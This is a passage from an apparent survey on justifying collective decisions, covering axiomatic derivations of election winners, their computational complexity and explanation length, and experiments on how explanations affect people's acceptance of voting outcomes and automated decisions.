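The proof also works for two different normative bases if some voting rule satisfies both. Boixel and Endriss point this out for the case where one basis contains the other.

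For elections with three voters and three alternatives, Black's rule satisfies all seven axioms that Boixel and Endriss use, including Condorcet and Reinforcement, which conflict only in larger elections. Since some of these axioms justify *a* for the three ballots, no selection from the seven can justify *b*.

### Checking a network's winner

Suppose a network receives the ballots abc, abc and cba and returns *b*. Every rule that satisfies Faithfulness, Cancellation and Reinforcement returns *a*, so the network must violate at least one of them. One can find out which by running it on two smaller elections, one with the single ballot abc and the other with the opposed ballots abc and cba. If it elects *a* in the first and all three alternatives in the second, its three results together violate Reinforcement. If it elects only *b* in the second, it violates Cancellation.

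*A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes* (Boixel, Endriss and de Haan, 2022) describes how its method can be used to prove, from some of a voting rule's results, that no rule with those results satisfies a certain axiom. The proof does not require access to the rule's inner workings, so the method applies equally well to a network with millions of parameters.

A check of a single election can have three results. In the first, the axioms justify the network's winner. The operator can then publish the derivation, which is valid however the network reached its answer. But passing the check is weak evidence about the network itself, because a network that always elects *a* would also pass on the ballots abc, abc and cba.

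The axioms may also justify a rival outcome, as they do when the network returns *b*. The operator then has to give up either the result or one of the axioms. Unlike a satisfaction rate, the justification for the rival shows which principles are at stake in the actual election.

The check may also be inconclusive because the axioms allow several results. In *Voting by Axioms*, Schmidtlein and Endriss (2023) say that axioms "force" a result if every rule that satisfies them returns it. Finding two rules that satisfy all the axioms but return different results for the same election proves that the axioms force nothing there. Two such rules exist for Anonymity, Neutrality, Condorcet and Pareto in the eight-voter election from the previous section, so those axioms neither support nor contradict the network's choice of *a*.

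Other axioms can settle that election. H. Peyton Young proved in 1974 that only the Borda voting rule satisfies Neutrality, Reinforcement, Faithfulness and Cancellation in elections of every size. On the eight ballots, *b* has 21 Borda points and *a* has 20, so those four axioms justify *b* and the network's choice violates at least one of them. A town therefore has grounds to object to the network's winner if it accepts Young's four axioms, but not if it accepts only the first group.

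Axioms that do not determine a winner may still exclude some alternatives. On the ballots abc and bac, the Pareto principle alone rules out *c* but does not settle the choice between *a* and *b*. An operator could therefore reject a network's choice of *c* without being able to justify either *a* or *b* over the other.

### Turning axioms into constraints

To find derivations automatically, Boixel and Endriss treat the winners of each possible election as an unknown. With three alternatives, each unknown has seven possible values, since any non-empty set of alternatives can win. Two voters can produce 48 profiles, counting those in which only one of them votes, and three voters can produce 342. Each axiom instance becomes a constraint on one or more unknowns.

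For the three ballots, W(abc) can stand for the winners when only one abc voter takes part, and similarly for the other groups. The relevant constraints are:

- W(abc) = {a}, from Faithfulness.
- W(abc, cba) = {a, b, c}, from Cancellation.
- If W(abc) and W(abc, cba) have any winners in common, then W(abc, abc, cba) consists of exactly those winners, from Reinforcement.
- W(abc, abc, cba) ≠ {a}, which the program adds to test whether *a* has to win.

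These four constraints contradict each other, but any three of them are compatible. For example, without the Faithfulness constraint, *b* can win both on the single ballot and on all three ballots. Computer scientists call such a collection a minimal unsatisfiable set. Once the program removes the constraint that *a* does not win, the other three are exactly the instances needed to justify *a*.

The full procedure has five steps:

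1. Write down a constraint for every instance of every axiom in the corpus, and record which axiom it came from.
2. Add the constraint that the target does not win.
3. Ask a constraint solver whether all the constraints can hold together. If they can, the axioms do not force the target and no justification exists.
4. If they cannot, extract a minimal unsatisfiable set that includes the constraint about the target.
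5. Look up the axioms behind the other constraints in the set and check that some voting rule satisfies them all. If none does, return to step 4 and try another set.

The last step enforces nontriviality. Boixel and Endriss prove that this procedure finds a justification whenever one exists.

A minimal unsatisfiable set is an unordered list, so a reader may not see how its members produce the contradiction. Boixel, Endriss and de Haan developed a method that turns the list into a proof. The proof assumes that the target does not win, then applies one instance from the list at a time, splitting into cases where necessary, until every case ends in a contradiction. De Jong's master's thesis, *Structured Justifications for Binary Aggregation* (University of Amsterdam, 2025), applies structured justifications to groups that vote yes or no on several issues.

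### Results for small elections

Boixel and Endriss tested all 216 profiles with three voters and three alternatives. In 12 of them, the majorities form a cycle, and Anonymity and Neutrality justify a three-way tie. The other 204 have a Condorcet winner, so the Condorcet axiom justifies that winner in one step. Some people reject this axiom, so Boixel and Endriss also tried using only the other six axioms, which justified the same winner in 168 of the 204 profiles.

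Boixel and Endriss found no justification without the Condorcet axiom for the remaining 36 profiles (204 - 168). One of these has the ballots abc, abc and bca. Borda gives *a* and *b* 4 points each, and Young's four axioms justify a tie, as his theorem suggests, but the derivation has to refer to elections with more than three voters. Boixel and Endriss allow only elections among the actual voters, because they doubt that an argument about imaginary additional voters would convince people.

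Finding all the justifications for one profile and one target took 5 to 30 minutes. The program listed every instance in advance, which quickly becomes impossible. With eight voters and four alternatives, there are about 153 billion profiles, or about 10.5 million if it does not matter who cast which ballot.

Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022) avoid writing down most of these instances in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*. Their program first looks for a justification among the instances that mention only the actual ballots. If it finds none, it adds instances that link the actual election to other elections, then instances that link those to further elections, and so on. It also skips instances that follow from others and uses ready-made combinations of axioms that often appear together. These shortcuts reduced the time for 762 profiles with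 four voters and four alternatives from about 22 hours to less than 40 minutes.

Nardi and colleagues used the principles of Faithfulness, Pareto, Cancellation, Neutrality, Reinforcement and Positive Responsiveness, which says that a winner that gains support must become the only winner. They built Anonymity into their model by recording only how many voters submitted each ranking. The table shows some of their results for random elections, in which every ranking was equally likely, and for "real" elections, which used samples from a library of real ballots.

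| Alternatives | Voters | Source | Profiles justified | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | Random | 180 of 180 | 0.9 s | 9 s |
| 3 | 12 | Real | 180 of 180 | 1.2 s | 26 s |
| 4 | 5 | Random | 113 of 180 | 12 s | 42 s |
| 4 | 8 | Random | 167 of 180 | 156 s | 546 s |
| 4 | 8 | Real | 161 of 180 | 57 s | 493 s |

These times are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the new program stops at the first justification it finds and ran on a computing cluster. Still, the program makes the method practical for a hiring committee that can wait a few minutes. The elections it can handle are far smaller than the 77 voters and seven alternatives that Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks accept.

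The program justified results more often as the number of voters grew. Nardi and colleagues suggest that this is because larger elections can be divided in more ways, so there are more ways to apply Reinforcement. Justifications may still exist for the 13 random elections in the fourth row where the program found none, because with four alternatives it stopped after three rounds of adding linked elections. This limit saved time and avoided longer derivations, which tend to be hard to follow.

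Every result that the program justified was the Borda result. Nardi and colleagues call this "not entirely surprising" because their axioms resemble Young's. It was in fact guaranteed, because Borda satisfies all the axioms they used, and a result is justified only if every rule satisfying the relevant axioms returns it. The experiment therefore shows how often these axioms are strong enough to determine a result, but it is not independent evidence for Borda. A network trained on Copeland could fail a check against the same axioms just because it copied Copeland correctly.

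### Why large elections are hard

Boixel and de Haan (2021) studied the worst-case difficulty of these tasks in *On the Complexity of Finding Justifications for Collective Decisions*. The difficulty depends on how the axioms are written. The Pareto axiom can be stated in one sentence, but it has a separate instance for each relevant profile and pair of alternatives.

| Task | All instances listed | Axioms stated compactly |
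|---|---|---|
| Check a proposed justification | DP-complete | NEXP-hard |
| Decide whether a justification exists | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete | NEXP-hard |

DP-complete problems combine two kinds of question. To check a justification, one has to show that no rule satisfying the instances returns a different result, and that certain rules exist, including one that satisfies the whole normative basis. Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete problems are probably harder, because one has to search for a suitable normative basis as well as check it. NEXP-hard problems provably have no algorithm that is fast in every case, so better programming cannot remove the difficulty in general.

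These results are less discouraging for someone reading a finished derivation, because the harder tasks fall mostly on the people who have to find it. Anyone can follow the three steps for abc, abc and cba, and naming Borda is enough to show that the axioms are compatible. A losing candidate has little reason to care whether one of the steps was unnecessary.

Both tasks can be done quickly if each axiom concerns only one profile at a time, as Pareto and Condorcet do, and all the instances are listed. Finding a justification can be hard if axioms may link even two profiles, as Neutrality does, but many useful derivations depend on such links.

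Schmidtlein and Endriss show that checking whether axioms force any result at all is coNP-complete when the axioms are written out in logical form, so it is probably easier than finding a justification. An operator could run this check first and search for a derivation only if the axioms force a result.

### Choosing axioms to get a winner

The obvious objection to this method is that whoever chooses the axioms chooses the winner. *Displaying Justifications for Collective Decisions* (Boixel, Endriss and Nardi, 2022), which presents an online version of the program, gives an example with five wine experts. Two rank Chianti first, Brunello second and Amarone third. The other three each give a different ranking: Brunello, Amarone, Chianti; Brunello, Chianti, Amarone; and Amarone, Chianti, Brunello.

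Chianti beats each of the other wines by three votes to two, so the Condorcet axiom justifies Chianti alone. But Neutrality, Pareto and Reinforcement justify a tie between Chianti and Brunello. The derivation begins with two experts who rank Amarone last and disagree about which of the other two is best. Pareto excludes Amarone, and Neutrality requires the other two to tie. Among the remaining three experts, each wine comes first, second and third once, so Neutrality requires all three wines to tie. When the two groups vote together, Reinforcement makes Chianti and Brunello the winners.

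Both justifications are correct. The coherence theorem implies that no voting rule can satisfy all four axioms in elections of this size, because it would have to return two different results for the same election. The program can show that principles conflict, but not which one to give up.

An official could even add an axiom to get a preferred winner. On the ballots abc, abc and cba, an official who wants *b* could propose that if only one alternative is ranked last by nobody, it should be the only winner. This principle has some appeal, since it protects voters from the result they like least. It justifies *b* in one step, and it is nontrivial because a known rule, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places, satisfies it. So the network's choice of *b* is justified to an audience that accepts this axiom.

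But if the official had to keep using the axiom, they would also have to accept its results in other elections, which they might not want. If 99 voters submit abc and one submits cba, *b* is still the only alternative that nobody ranks last, so the axiom elects *b* although 99 of the 100 voters prefer *a*. The axiom also contradicts Cancellation when the only two ballots are abc and cba, so the official could not use both axioms in one justification.

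A derivation therefore cannot settle a dispute about which axioms to accept, as the objection says. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) say that mathematics cannot determine which properties are reasonable enough to be axioms, and that deciding this takes philosophical or ethical argument, or common sense. They propose measuring an axiom's strength by the share of all voting rules that violate it, but a weaker axiom is not necessarily easier to defend. With three alternatives, requiring that *b* alone win on one particular profile excludes only six sevenths of all rules, yet it is much harder to defend than neutrality, which excludes nearly all of them.

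### Ranking the axioms before the vote

A group can make it harder for members to pick axioms that favor the result they want by settling on the axioms before anyone votes. Schmidtlein and Endriss propose that the group rank several sets of axioms from most to least desirable. After the vote, the group goes down the list to the first set that forces a result, and adopts that result. If the last set determines a complete voting rule, as Young's four axioms do, the group always gets a result.

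For example, if a group put the Condorcet axiom first and Young's axioms second, the wine experts would choose Chianti. If the order were reversed, Chianti and Brunello would tie. A committee that chose the order without knowing the ballots could not have known which wine it would favour, although it might have guessed.

Ranking every set of axioms would be laborious, so Schmidtlein and Endriss suggest deriving the ranking from judgements about single axioms. One method rates each axiom by how difficult it is to persuade people to accept it, with higher numbers for more difficult axioms. If Pareto is rated 1, Condorcet 3 and Anonymity 5, the group would try Pareto and Condorcet together, with a total of 4, before Anonymity alone. Voters could dispute these ratings, which are also judgements. In *Voting by Axioms (Extended Abstract)* (2024), Schmidtlein and Endriss accept that the decisions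 will be appropriate only if the axioms are appropriate.

A list that ranks the Condorcet axiom first and Young's axioms second always gives the same results as Black's rule, but Black's rule violates Reinforcement, one of Young's four axioms. In the earlier example with nine voters, the group would use Young's axioms, including Reinforcement, to declare a tie in the committee of six. It would then use the Condorcet axiom to elect *b* in the joint election, and that result would violate Reinforcement.

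This cannot happen in the same way with axioms that concern one profile at a time. Schmidtlein and Endriss prove that for any such axiom, the results are consistent with a rule that satisfies the axiom in every election where the group relies on it. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, present a counterexample to a looser statement of this claim, in which the combined procedure violates both axioms on the list. But each violation occurs in an election where the group relied on the other axiom, so the example does not refute the theorem, though it shows that the group may not satisfy both axioms in every election.

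### What a derivation implies about other elections

Abramowitz and Mattei also argue that a justification can mislead people even if every step is correct. Suppose a group uses Black's rule, an election has no Condorcet winner, and an official tells a voter that the group chose the winner by Borda. The winner is indeed the Borda winner, but the official's statement implies that the group would have followed Borda even if the ballots had been different. Abramowitz and Mattei call this "counterfactual deception". A voter who wants the group to use Borda in every election can complain about it, but a voter who only wanted the Borda winner to win this time cannot.

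The same problem arises if an operator uses a network to choose *a* and then publishes the derivation from Faithfulness, Cancellation and Reinforcement. The derivation shows that *a* is the only result compatible with those axioms. But readers could reasonably infer that the operator follows the axioms in general, although the network might violate them in the next election. Giving each group of voters the derivation that appeals to it most would be worse, because the derivations could imply incompatible rules.

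An operator could avoid this by announcing a set of axioms in advance and promising to override the network whenever the axioms justify a different result. The derivation would then be part of the procedure instead of a defence written afterwards. In small elections, where a program can find most derivations within minutes, the network would decide only the cases that the program could not settle. Those decisions would still need another defence, and voters should know which elections the network decided.

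## Shorter justifications and how people respond to them

A derivation from accepted axioms helps a losing voter only if the voter can follow it. The derivation for the ballots abc, abc and cba takes three steps, but a program can also find correct derivations that are far too long to read. Researchers have therefore studied how to lay derivations out, how short they can be, and what briefer evidence could replace them. Others have tested whether people accept a result more readily when given reasons for it.

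### Laying out a derivation as a tree

Boixel and colleagues illustrate their proof method with a committee that has to hold a song contest on either Earth or the planet Kepler-452b. Abb and Bah prefer Earth, and Cus prefers Kepler. The committee accepts Faithfulness, Anonymity, Neutrality and Reinforcement. The proof that Earth must win runs as follows:

1. Suppose Earth is not the only winner when all three vote.
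2. If only Abb votes, Earth wins, by Faithfulness.
3. If only Bah and Cus vote, either Earth wins alone or it does not. The proof splits into these two cases.
4. If Earth wins alone, Reinforcement makes it the only winner when Abb joins them. This contradicts the first step.
5. If it does not, Kepler wins or the planets tie. Exchanging the planets on both ballots turns Bah's ballot into Cus's and Cus's into Bah's. Neutrality says that this exchanges the winners, and Anonymity says that it leaves them unchanged, so the planets must tie. Reinforcement again makes Earth the only winner when Abb joins, which contradicts the first step.

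Boixel and colleagues prove that this process always ends, and that every case ends in a contradiction exactly when the axioms force the result. The same axiom instances can produce a clear tree or a confusing one, depending on the order of the steps. In the worst case, the tree grows exponentially with the number of voters and alternatives.

Most people would be satisfied to hear that two of the three members prefer Earth. The longer proof is worth reading only for someone who asks why the majority should decide.

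### How long a Borda derivation has to be

Justifications of Borda results can avoid exponential growth in length. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) proved in *Explainable Voting* that every Borda result has a derivation whose number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of alternatives. Their derivations use seven axioms, including Cancellation, Reinforcement and some direct consequences of Reinforcement.

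The proof relies on the fact that Borda's winners depend only on the margins in the head-to-head contests. One can therefore take small elections with obvious winners and combine them into an election with the same margins as the real one. On the seven ballots from earlier (three abc, two bca, two cba), *b* leads *a* by one vote, *c* leads *a* by one, and *b* leads *c* by three. The method then gives this derivation:

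| Ballots | Reason | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| bac, bca | Both voters rank *b* first and they disagree about the other two. | *b* |
| abc, bca, cab | Each alternative is first, second and last once. | *a*, *b* and *c* |
| These five ballots together | Reinforcement | *b* |
| The seven real ballots and the reverse of each of the five | Every contest is a tie, so Cancellation applies. | *a*, *b* and *c* |
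| All 17 ballots from the two rows above | Reinforcement | *b* |
| The seven real ballots | Taking away the five ballots and their reversals, which tie by Cancellation, does not change the winner. | *b* |

The five invented ballots have the same margins as the seven real ones, so every contest in the fourth row is a tie.

An election with three alternatives has three pairwise margins, one with four has six, and one with ten has 45. The number of voters hardly affects the length of the explanation, because extra voters only change how many copies of each small election it uses. Peters and colleagues also explain the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which had more than 3,000 voters, and that explanation is barely longer than the one for their eight-voter example.

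In the eight-voter example, *a* wins under Borda although only one voter ranks it first, so supporters of other alternatives might well want a reason. But the derivation by Peters and colleagues uses 16 copies of each ballot, or 128 ballots in all. It is short partly because it uses imaginary voters, which Boixel and Endriss ruled out.

They also proved that no derivation method can do much better with these axioms, because in almost every large election the number of steps must grow with the square of the number of alternatives. Each small election at the start of a derivation supplies one pattern of margins. If a derivation uses fewer patterns than there are margins, combining them cannot reproduce the margins of a typical election. Some other voting rule is then consistent with every step of the derivation but elects a different alternative, so the derivation does not prove its conclusion.

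This limit applies to a broad class of axioms, but not to all of them. Peters and colleagues note that axioms about Borda totals might allow derivations whose length grows only in proportion to the number of alternatives, but they know of no suitable set of such axioms. Derivations for Plurality and for approval voting, in which voters name all the alternatives they find acceptable, do grow at that slower rate.

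A group choosing among five restaurants would have little trouble with an explanation involving ten margins. But Peters and colleagues also discuss a system that used Borda to allocate donated food among hundreds of charities. With 200 charities there are 19,900 margins, and they call an explanation of about that length a "nonstarter".

### Derivations or score totals

Peters and colleagues presented their work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews, *Explainable Voting* (2020), describes a long disagreement about whether such derivations are relevant to explaining machine learning.

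One argument was that people who want a decision to follow from certain axioms need an explanation in terms of those axioms. The Borda totals for the seven ballots (9 for *b*, 6 each for *a* and *c*) show why Borda elects *b*, but not why *b* should win. Connecting the totals to the axioms would also require a long proof that Borda satisfies them.

The opposing argument was that there may be few such people. Someone who finds the axioms reasonable but does not feel strongly about them might prefer to hear that Borda satisfies them and then see the totals. The reviewers could not think of a voting rule for which this kind of explanation would be longer than a derivation.

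When the rule is known, the second argument seems right for most voters. They can check three totals in a minute and trust mathematicians for the proof about Borda, as they trust engineers when they cross a bridge. A derivation mainly helps voters who doubt the rule or distrust the experts.

The case for derivations is stronger when the rule is learned. If a network outputs 0.51 for *a* and 0.49 for *b*, a voter cannot recompute those numbers from the ballots the way they could recompute totals, and no theorem connects the numbers to axioms.

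Peters and colleagues had a different use in mind, which they call virtual democracy. Developers train a model of each voter's preferences, and a written rule such as Borda combines the predicted rankings. A derivation can justify how the rule combined the rankings, but it cannot show that the models predicted them correctly. A voter whose model is wrong would receive a valid argument based on a ranking they do not hold.

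### Enough results to settle the winner

*Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) reduces the amount of voting data a reader has to check. It treats an election as a tournament, which records who beats whom head to head. A minimal support for a winner is a set of these results that guarantees the win whatever the other results are, and that would not guarantee it if any result were removed.

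One of the rules they study selects the top cycle, which is the set of candidates who each have a chain of victories leading to every other candidate. Suppose that *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *d*. These three results, out of the six contests among four candidates, are enough to place *a* in the top cycle. With m candidates, the smallest support for this rule always contains m - 1 results.

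The support is a complete proof that the rule selects *a*, but it can be a weak argument that *a* should win. The three results don't show whether *a* lost to both *c* and *d*. If *d* beat *a*, the chain forms a cycle and each of the four candidates has an equally short support, so a voter could not learn from *a*'s support why *a* should win rather than *d*.

Supports for other rules can be larger. Under Copeland, a candidate who beats everyone needs only those victories, but with ten candidates some winners need 36 of the 45 pairwise results. For Borda, Contet and colleagues count individual voters' comparisons. The seven ballots contain 21 of these, and ten are enough for *b*: the nine that *b* wins and one in which a voter prefers *c* to *a*. Those ten guarantee *b* nine points and limit each rival to at most nine.

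Contet and colleagues give fast algorithms for finding the smallest supports under five of their six rules. An election office verifying a result would then know which ballots or contests to recheck. But supports tend to be longest when a result is most likely to be disputed. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* reports that, in simulations with scoring rules, the smallest explanation grew as the winner's margin shrank and as voters agreed less.

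### Why a candidate lost

Someone who supported *a* may care more about why *a* lost than why *b* won. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, look for the smallest set of results that makes a candidate a necessary loser, one that loses however the remaining contests turn out. They cite research suggesting that publishing all the votes and the rule is not enough to create trust, and that people care most about explanations when a decision goes against them.

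On the seven ballots, *a* loses eight of its 14 comparisons with the other alternatives, so it can have at most six Borda points. The 21 comparisons produce 21 points in total, so *b* and *c* together have at least 15, and one of them must have at least eight. The eight defeats are therefore enough to prove that *a* loses under Borda, without having to identify the winner.

A similar argument works for the Copeland rule. If five candidates meet in ten contests and *d* loses three of its four, *d* wins at most one. The other four win at least nine contests between them, so at least one wins three or more.

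These proofs can also work as arguments. Many people would accept "Your candidate lost most of its comparisons" as a reason without having heard of Borda or Copeland. But it would not satisfy someone who thinks first places matter most, since *a* has more of them than either rival.

### Prices for an elected committee

A committee usually cannot give every voter what they want, so voters may ask how much influence they had. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) uses a price system to answer them. Each voter approves some candidates and gets an imaginary budget. Each elected candidate costs 1, and voters can spend only on elected candidates they approve. The supporters of an unelected candidate can have at most 1 left over in total, because otherwise they could have afforded that candidate.

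Suppose six voters elect a committee of three. Four voters approve *p*, *q* and *r*, and the other two approve only *s*. The table compares two possible committees.

| | Committee *p*, *q*, *s* | Committee *p*, *q*, *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the four voters | 2 in total, 0.50 each | 3 in total, 0.75 each on average |
| Cost to the two voters | 1 in total, 0.50 each | 0 |
| Most the two voters can have left | No limit, because *s* won | 1 in total, because *s* lost |
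| Can all six budgets be equal? | Yes, at 0.50 | No |

Someone might complain about the first committee that *r* has four approvals but lost to *s*, who has two. The answer is that, in the price system, the supporters of *r* spent their whole budgets on *p* and *q*. Under the second committee, the four voters need an average of 0.75 each. If the other two voters also had 0.75 each, they could have bought *s* with their combined 1.50. The committee is therefore compatible only with unequal budgets, which supports a complaint by those two voters.

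Every committee has some price system, so publishing one does not by itself justify the committee. The normative reason is that the budgets are equal or nearly equal. Boehmer and colleagues show that the smallest budget is linked to formal guarantees of proportional representation. A group that believes the candidates with the most approvals should always win would reject this standard and choose *p*, *q* and *r*.

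Many price systems can fit the same committee, so an operator has some room to choose a flattering one. Boehmer and colleagues therefore propose a fixed method in which voters gradually receive money and spend it on candidates they approve. The method satisfies all but one of the axioms they set for such explanations, and they prove that the axiom it fails conflicts with three of the others.

The method needs only the ballots and the elected committee, so it also works when nobody knows how the committee was chosen. In experiments, Boehmer and colleagues could detect when individual voters had unequal influence over a selection.

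### What remains when a network chooses

Suppose now that a network picked the winner, and that its operator offers one of these kinds of evidence afterwards.

| Evidence | With a written rule | With a network |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation from axioms | Gives a normative reason to people who accept the axioms | Gives the same reason, but does not show that the network follows the axioms |
| Score totals | Show that the rule was applied correctly | Show only that a known rule agrees with the network |
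| Minimal support or necessary loser | Proves that the rule selects or rejects the candidate | Proves what a known rule would do |
| Price system | Gives a normative reason if people want equal influence and the budgets are nearly equal | Gives the same reason |

The two kinds of evidence that lose the least never depended on the procedure. Contet and colleagues (2025) see this independence as a weakness of axiomatic justifications, because different good reasons can support several outcomes, and an argument that a decision is good may not explain how it was reached. This objection is fair only if the operator presents the derivation as the network's reasoning.

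One could also look for a minimal support of the network itself, such as a small group of ballots that fixes its output however the others vote. Finding the smallest such group is generally intractable for arbitrary classifiers, and it would show only that the network had to choose candidate *a* given those ballots. With Copeland, readers can see that the support consists of victories, which most people count in a candidate's favour.

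A very short support can give a normative reason for an outcome as well as a way to check it. On the seven ballots, *b* beats *a* and *b* beats *c*. These two results prove that Copeland elects *b*, and they are also exactly the conditions under which the Condorcet axiom requires *b* to win.

### Satisfaction with a losing result

In *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) asked 465 people recruited online to imagine being one of 29 voters choosing the best of three cereal brands. Each participant received a ranking of the brands and a bonus that depended on how high the winner ranked. The winner was always second or third in the participant's ranking. Participants saw the votes and the winner but not the voting rule.

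About a third of the participants received no explanation. Another third saw up to three reasons that a program generated from measures such as first places, Borda points and head-to-head victories. The rest saw the three most convincing reasons written by other people. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, their satisfaction with the result and whether the winner was rightly elected.

Both kinds of explanation closed 13 to 22 percent of the gap between the average ratings and a perfect score. An average of 3 would rise by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. The effect was larger among people whose third choice had won. The program's explanations, but not the human-written ones, significantly reduced the share of people who thought another brand should have won.

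The experiment also shows that acceptance is weak evidence of correctness. Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues used two of their vote tables twice, with a different winner each time. For each table, one winner led only in first-place votes and the other led on all five other measures, yet they could supply reasons for both. Acceptance rose for each winner, although only slightly for the one with the most first-place votes, perhaps because people are already familiar with Plurality. Some of the human-written reasons cited measures on which the winner was not the best of the three brands.

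### Perceived justice in decisions about individuals

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied explanations of automated decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts. All the decisions were fictional and went against the person concerned. After interviewing 19 people in a laboratory, they compared four styles of explanation online:

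- how much each input counted for or against the person
- how much an input would have to change to alter the decision
- the most similar case in the training data
- statistics about people in the same demographic groups

In one online study, 325 participants each saw one style of explanation, or none, across 12 cases. The style made little difference. Ratings of whether a loan decision was fair did vary by style, but the reported statistics imply that style accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in those ratings.

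In another study, 65 participants saw all four styles applied to the same person. Style now accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in how fair they rated the loan process. Participants tended to rate decisions as less just when the explanation cited a similar case, especially compared with explanations of what would have changed the result. One interviewee objected that a person should not be expected to perform badly because someone similar had.

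Applicants usually see one explanation from one lender, so the larger study is closer to ordinary experience. Binns and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves and deliberately did not examine whether an explanation matches a model's actual logic, so their results concern how explanations sound. They found that people who thought a process was fair also tended to think the outcome was deserved, with a correlation of 0.69. A bank could exploit this by giving a fair-sounding explanation for a bad decision.

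### Explaining a fairer but more complicated rule

*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of spending a public budget. The usual method, which the paper calls Greedy, funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The Method of Equal Shares divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

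In March 2023, 180 students in Zurich saw simulated results from both methods, labelled only A and B. They rated how fair each result was before and after an explanation, and the researchers later converted the ratings to a scale from -2 to 2. One group read an explanation of how the methods work. Another saw how much approved spending each simulated voter received, and a third saw how the money was divided among districts and types of project.

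| Explanation | Greedy, before and after | Equal Shares, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| How the methods work | 0.11 to 0.16 | 0.54 to 1.03 |
| Benefits to individual voters | slightly negative to slightly positive | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Shares of districts and project types | near zero to -0.31 | 0.64 to 0.97 |

Equal Shares gained most from the description of how it works, although only 49 percent of the students who read it said they understood the method well, compared with 87 percent for Greedy. Perhaps they understood the principle of equal budgets but could not follow the calculation. If so, people can justify a written rule with a simple main idea to others who could not apply it. Nobody could describe a network with millions of parameters in a similar way.

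The explanation by district is the most useful for separating acceptance from correctness, because it made one of the results look worse. Students apparently used it to judge whether the money was distributed fairly. They also tended to find Greedy fairer when it funded more of the projects they had voted for, but Yang and colleagues found no significant link of this kind for Equal Shares.

The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effects. Every group received an explanation, so some of the change could have come from rating the results a second time. The students also knew that the results were simulated and that their own votes had not produced them.

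The Swiss city of Aarau nevertheless drew on the experiment in 2023 when it used Equal Shares to distribute 50,000 francs. The city explained the method before the vote and published the division among districts afterwards. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, whereas Greedy would have funded seven, with a higher average cost.

*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) argues that such methods are more legitimate if even citizens whose projects lose come to prefer the results. Their preference is reasonable evidence of legitimacy when they know what the alternatives were and how each method treats them, but much weaker evidence if they have seen only information chosen to support the result.

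### Trust in a result fixed in advance

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested what people accept when a decision always goes against them. Its 181 participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour. Some had first talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions for about 45 minutes. Some also used a display that arranged interviewees by how much a language model predicted they would support the proposal, and played recordings of them describing relevant experiences.

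Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and reported understanding of it by 0.77. These effects are large, given that participants spent only a few minutes on a website. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though this result is less certain. Participants' own views on the policies did not measurably change, so the display seems to have made them more willing to accept a decision they disagreed with, without persuading them that they were wrong.

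The effect on trust was much smaller, about 0.18 standard deviations, among people who had taken the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted more strongly when the decision went against them. This matters for public institutions because people with a real stake in a decision may be more like the interviewed group.

The researchers had fixed every result in advance, and they selected the profiles in the display so that the average predicted support matched the announced decision. Supporters and opponents of the higher minimum wage both saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real but was reassured by hearing their own recording, which was genuine but was not evidence that the crowd was representative.

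The display therefore increased trust in opposite decisions on the same proposal. The participants had no way to discover the selection, so this does not make their trust irrational. But an institution cannot cite high trust as evidence that its decision was right, or even that it counted the votes honestly.

### Whether people understand the reasons

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested explanations of restaurant recommendations for groups and found that they did not measurably improve users' understanding, judged either by performance on assignments or by users' own assessment. Participants may have looked only at the group's ratings and earlier recommendations. The study also cites earlier work in which explanations of group recommendations did not affect perceived fairness or satisfaction.

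The voting experiments mostly used single facts, pictures or descriptions of a method, not derivations with several steps. *Automated justification of collective decisions* (Endriss, 2022), which announced the Amsterdam group's online demonstration, invited visitors to rate the justifications the demonstration produced. Ratings would show which derivations people like. To find out whether a derivation helps people judge a result, researchers could give some people a valid derivation and others a version with a false step, then compare how many in each group accept the winner. If the numbers were similar, the derivation would be reassuring people rather than helping them judge the result, and an operator could reassure them just as well with a false one.

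## Justifying decisions about individuals with norms and precedents

Voting theorists can derive winners from exact axioms, but nobody has comparable axioms for deciding welfare claims, loans or university places. However, laws and written policies usually apply to these decisions, and officials have decided similar cases before. Researchers have tried using both these norms and past decisions to justify what a learned system decides.

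### Answering a challenge with a norm

Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision need its rationale as well as information about the system. Hénin and Le Métayer, who tie justification to an outside norm, developed Algocate, a framework that lets people question a decision and receive answers tailored to their questions.

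Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this kind of justification with a loan:

1. An applicant contests a refusal.
2. The bank cites a norm and the fact that makes it apply. Its credit policy, based on a national regulation, forbids loans to people whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45 percent, and the applicant's ratio does.
3. The applicant replies that a new permanent job has raised her income.
4. The bank says that the rule protects borrowers from taking on too much debt, and that it must apply the same standard to everyone.

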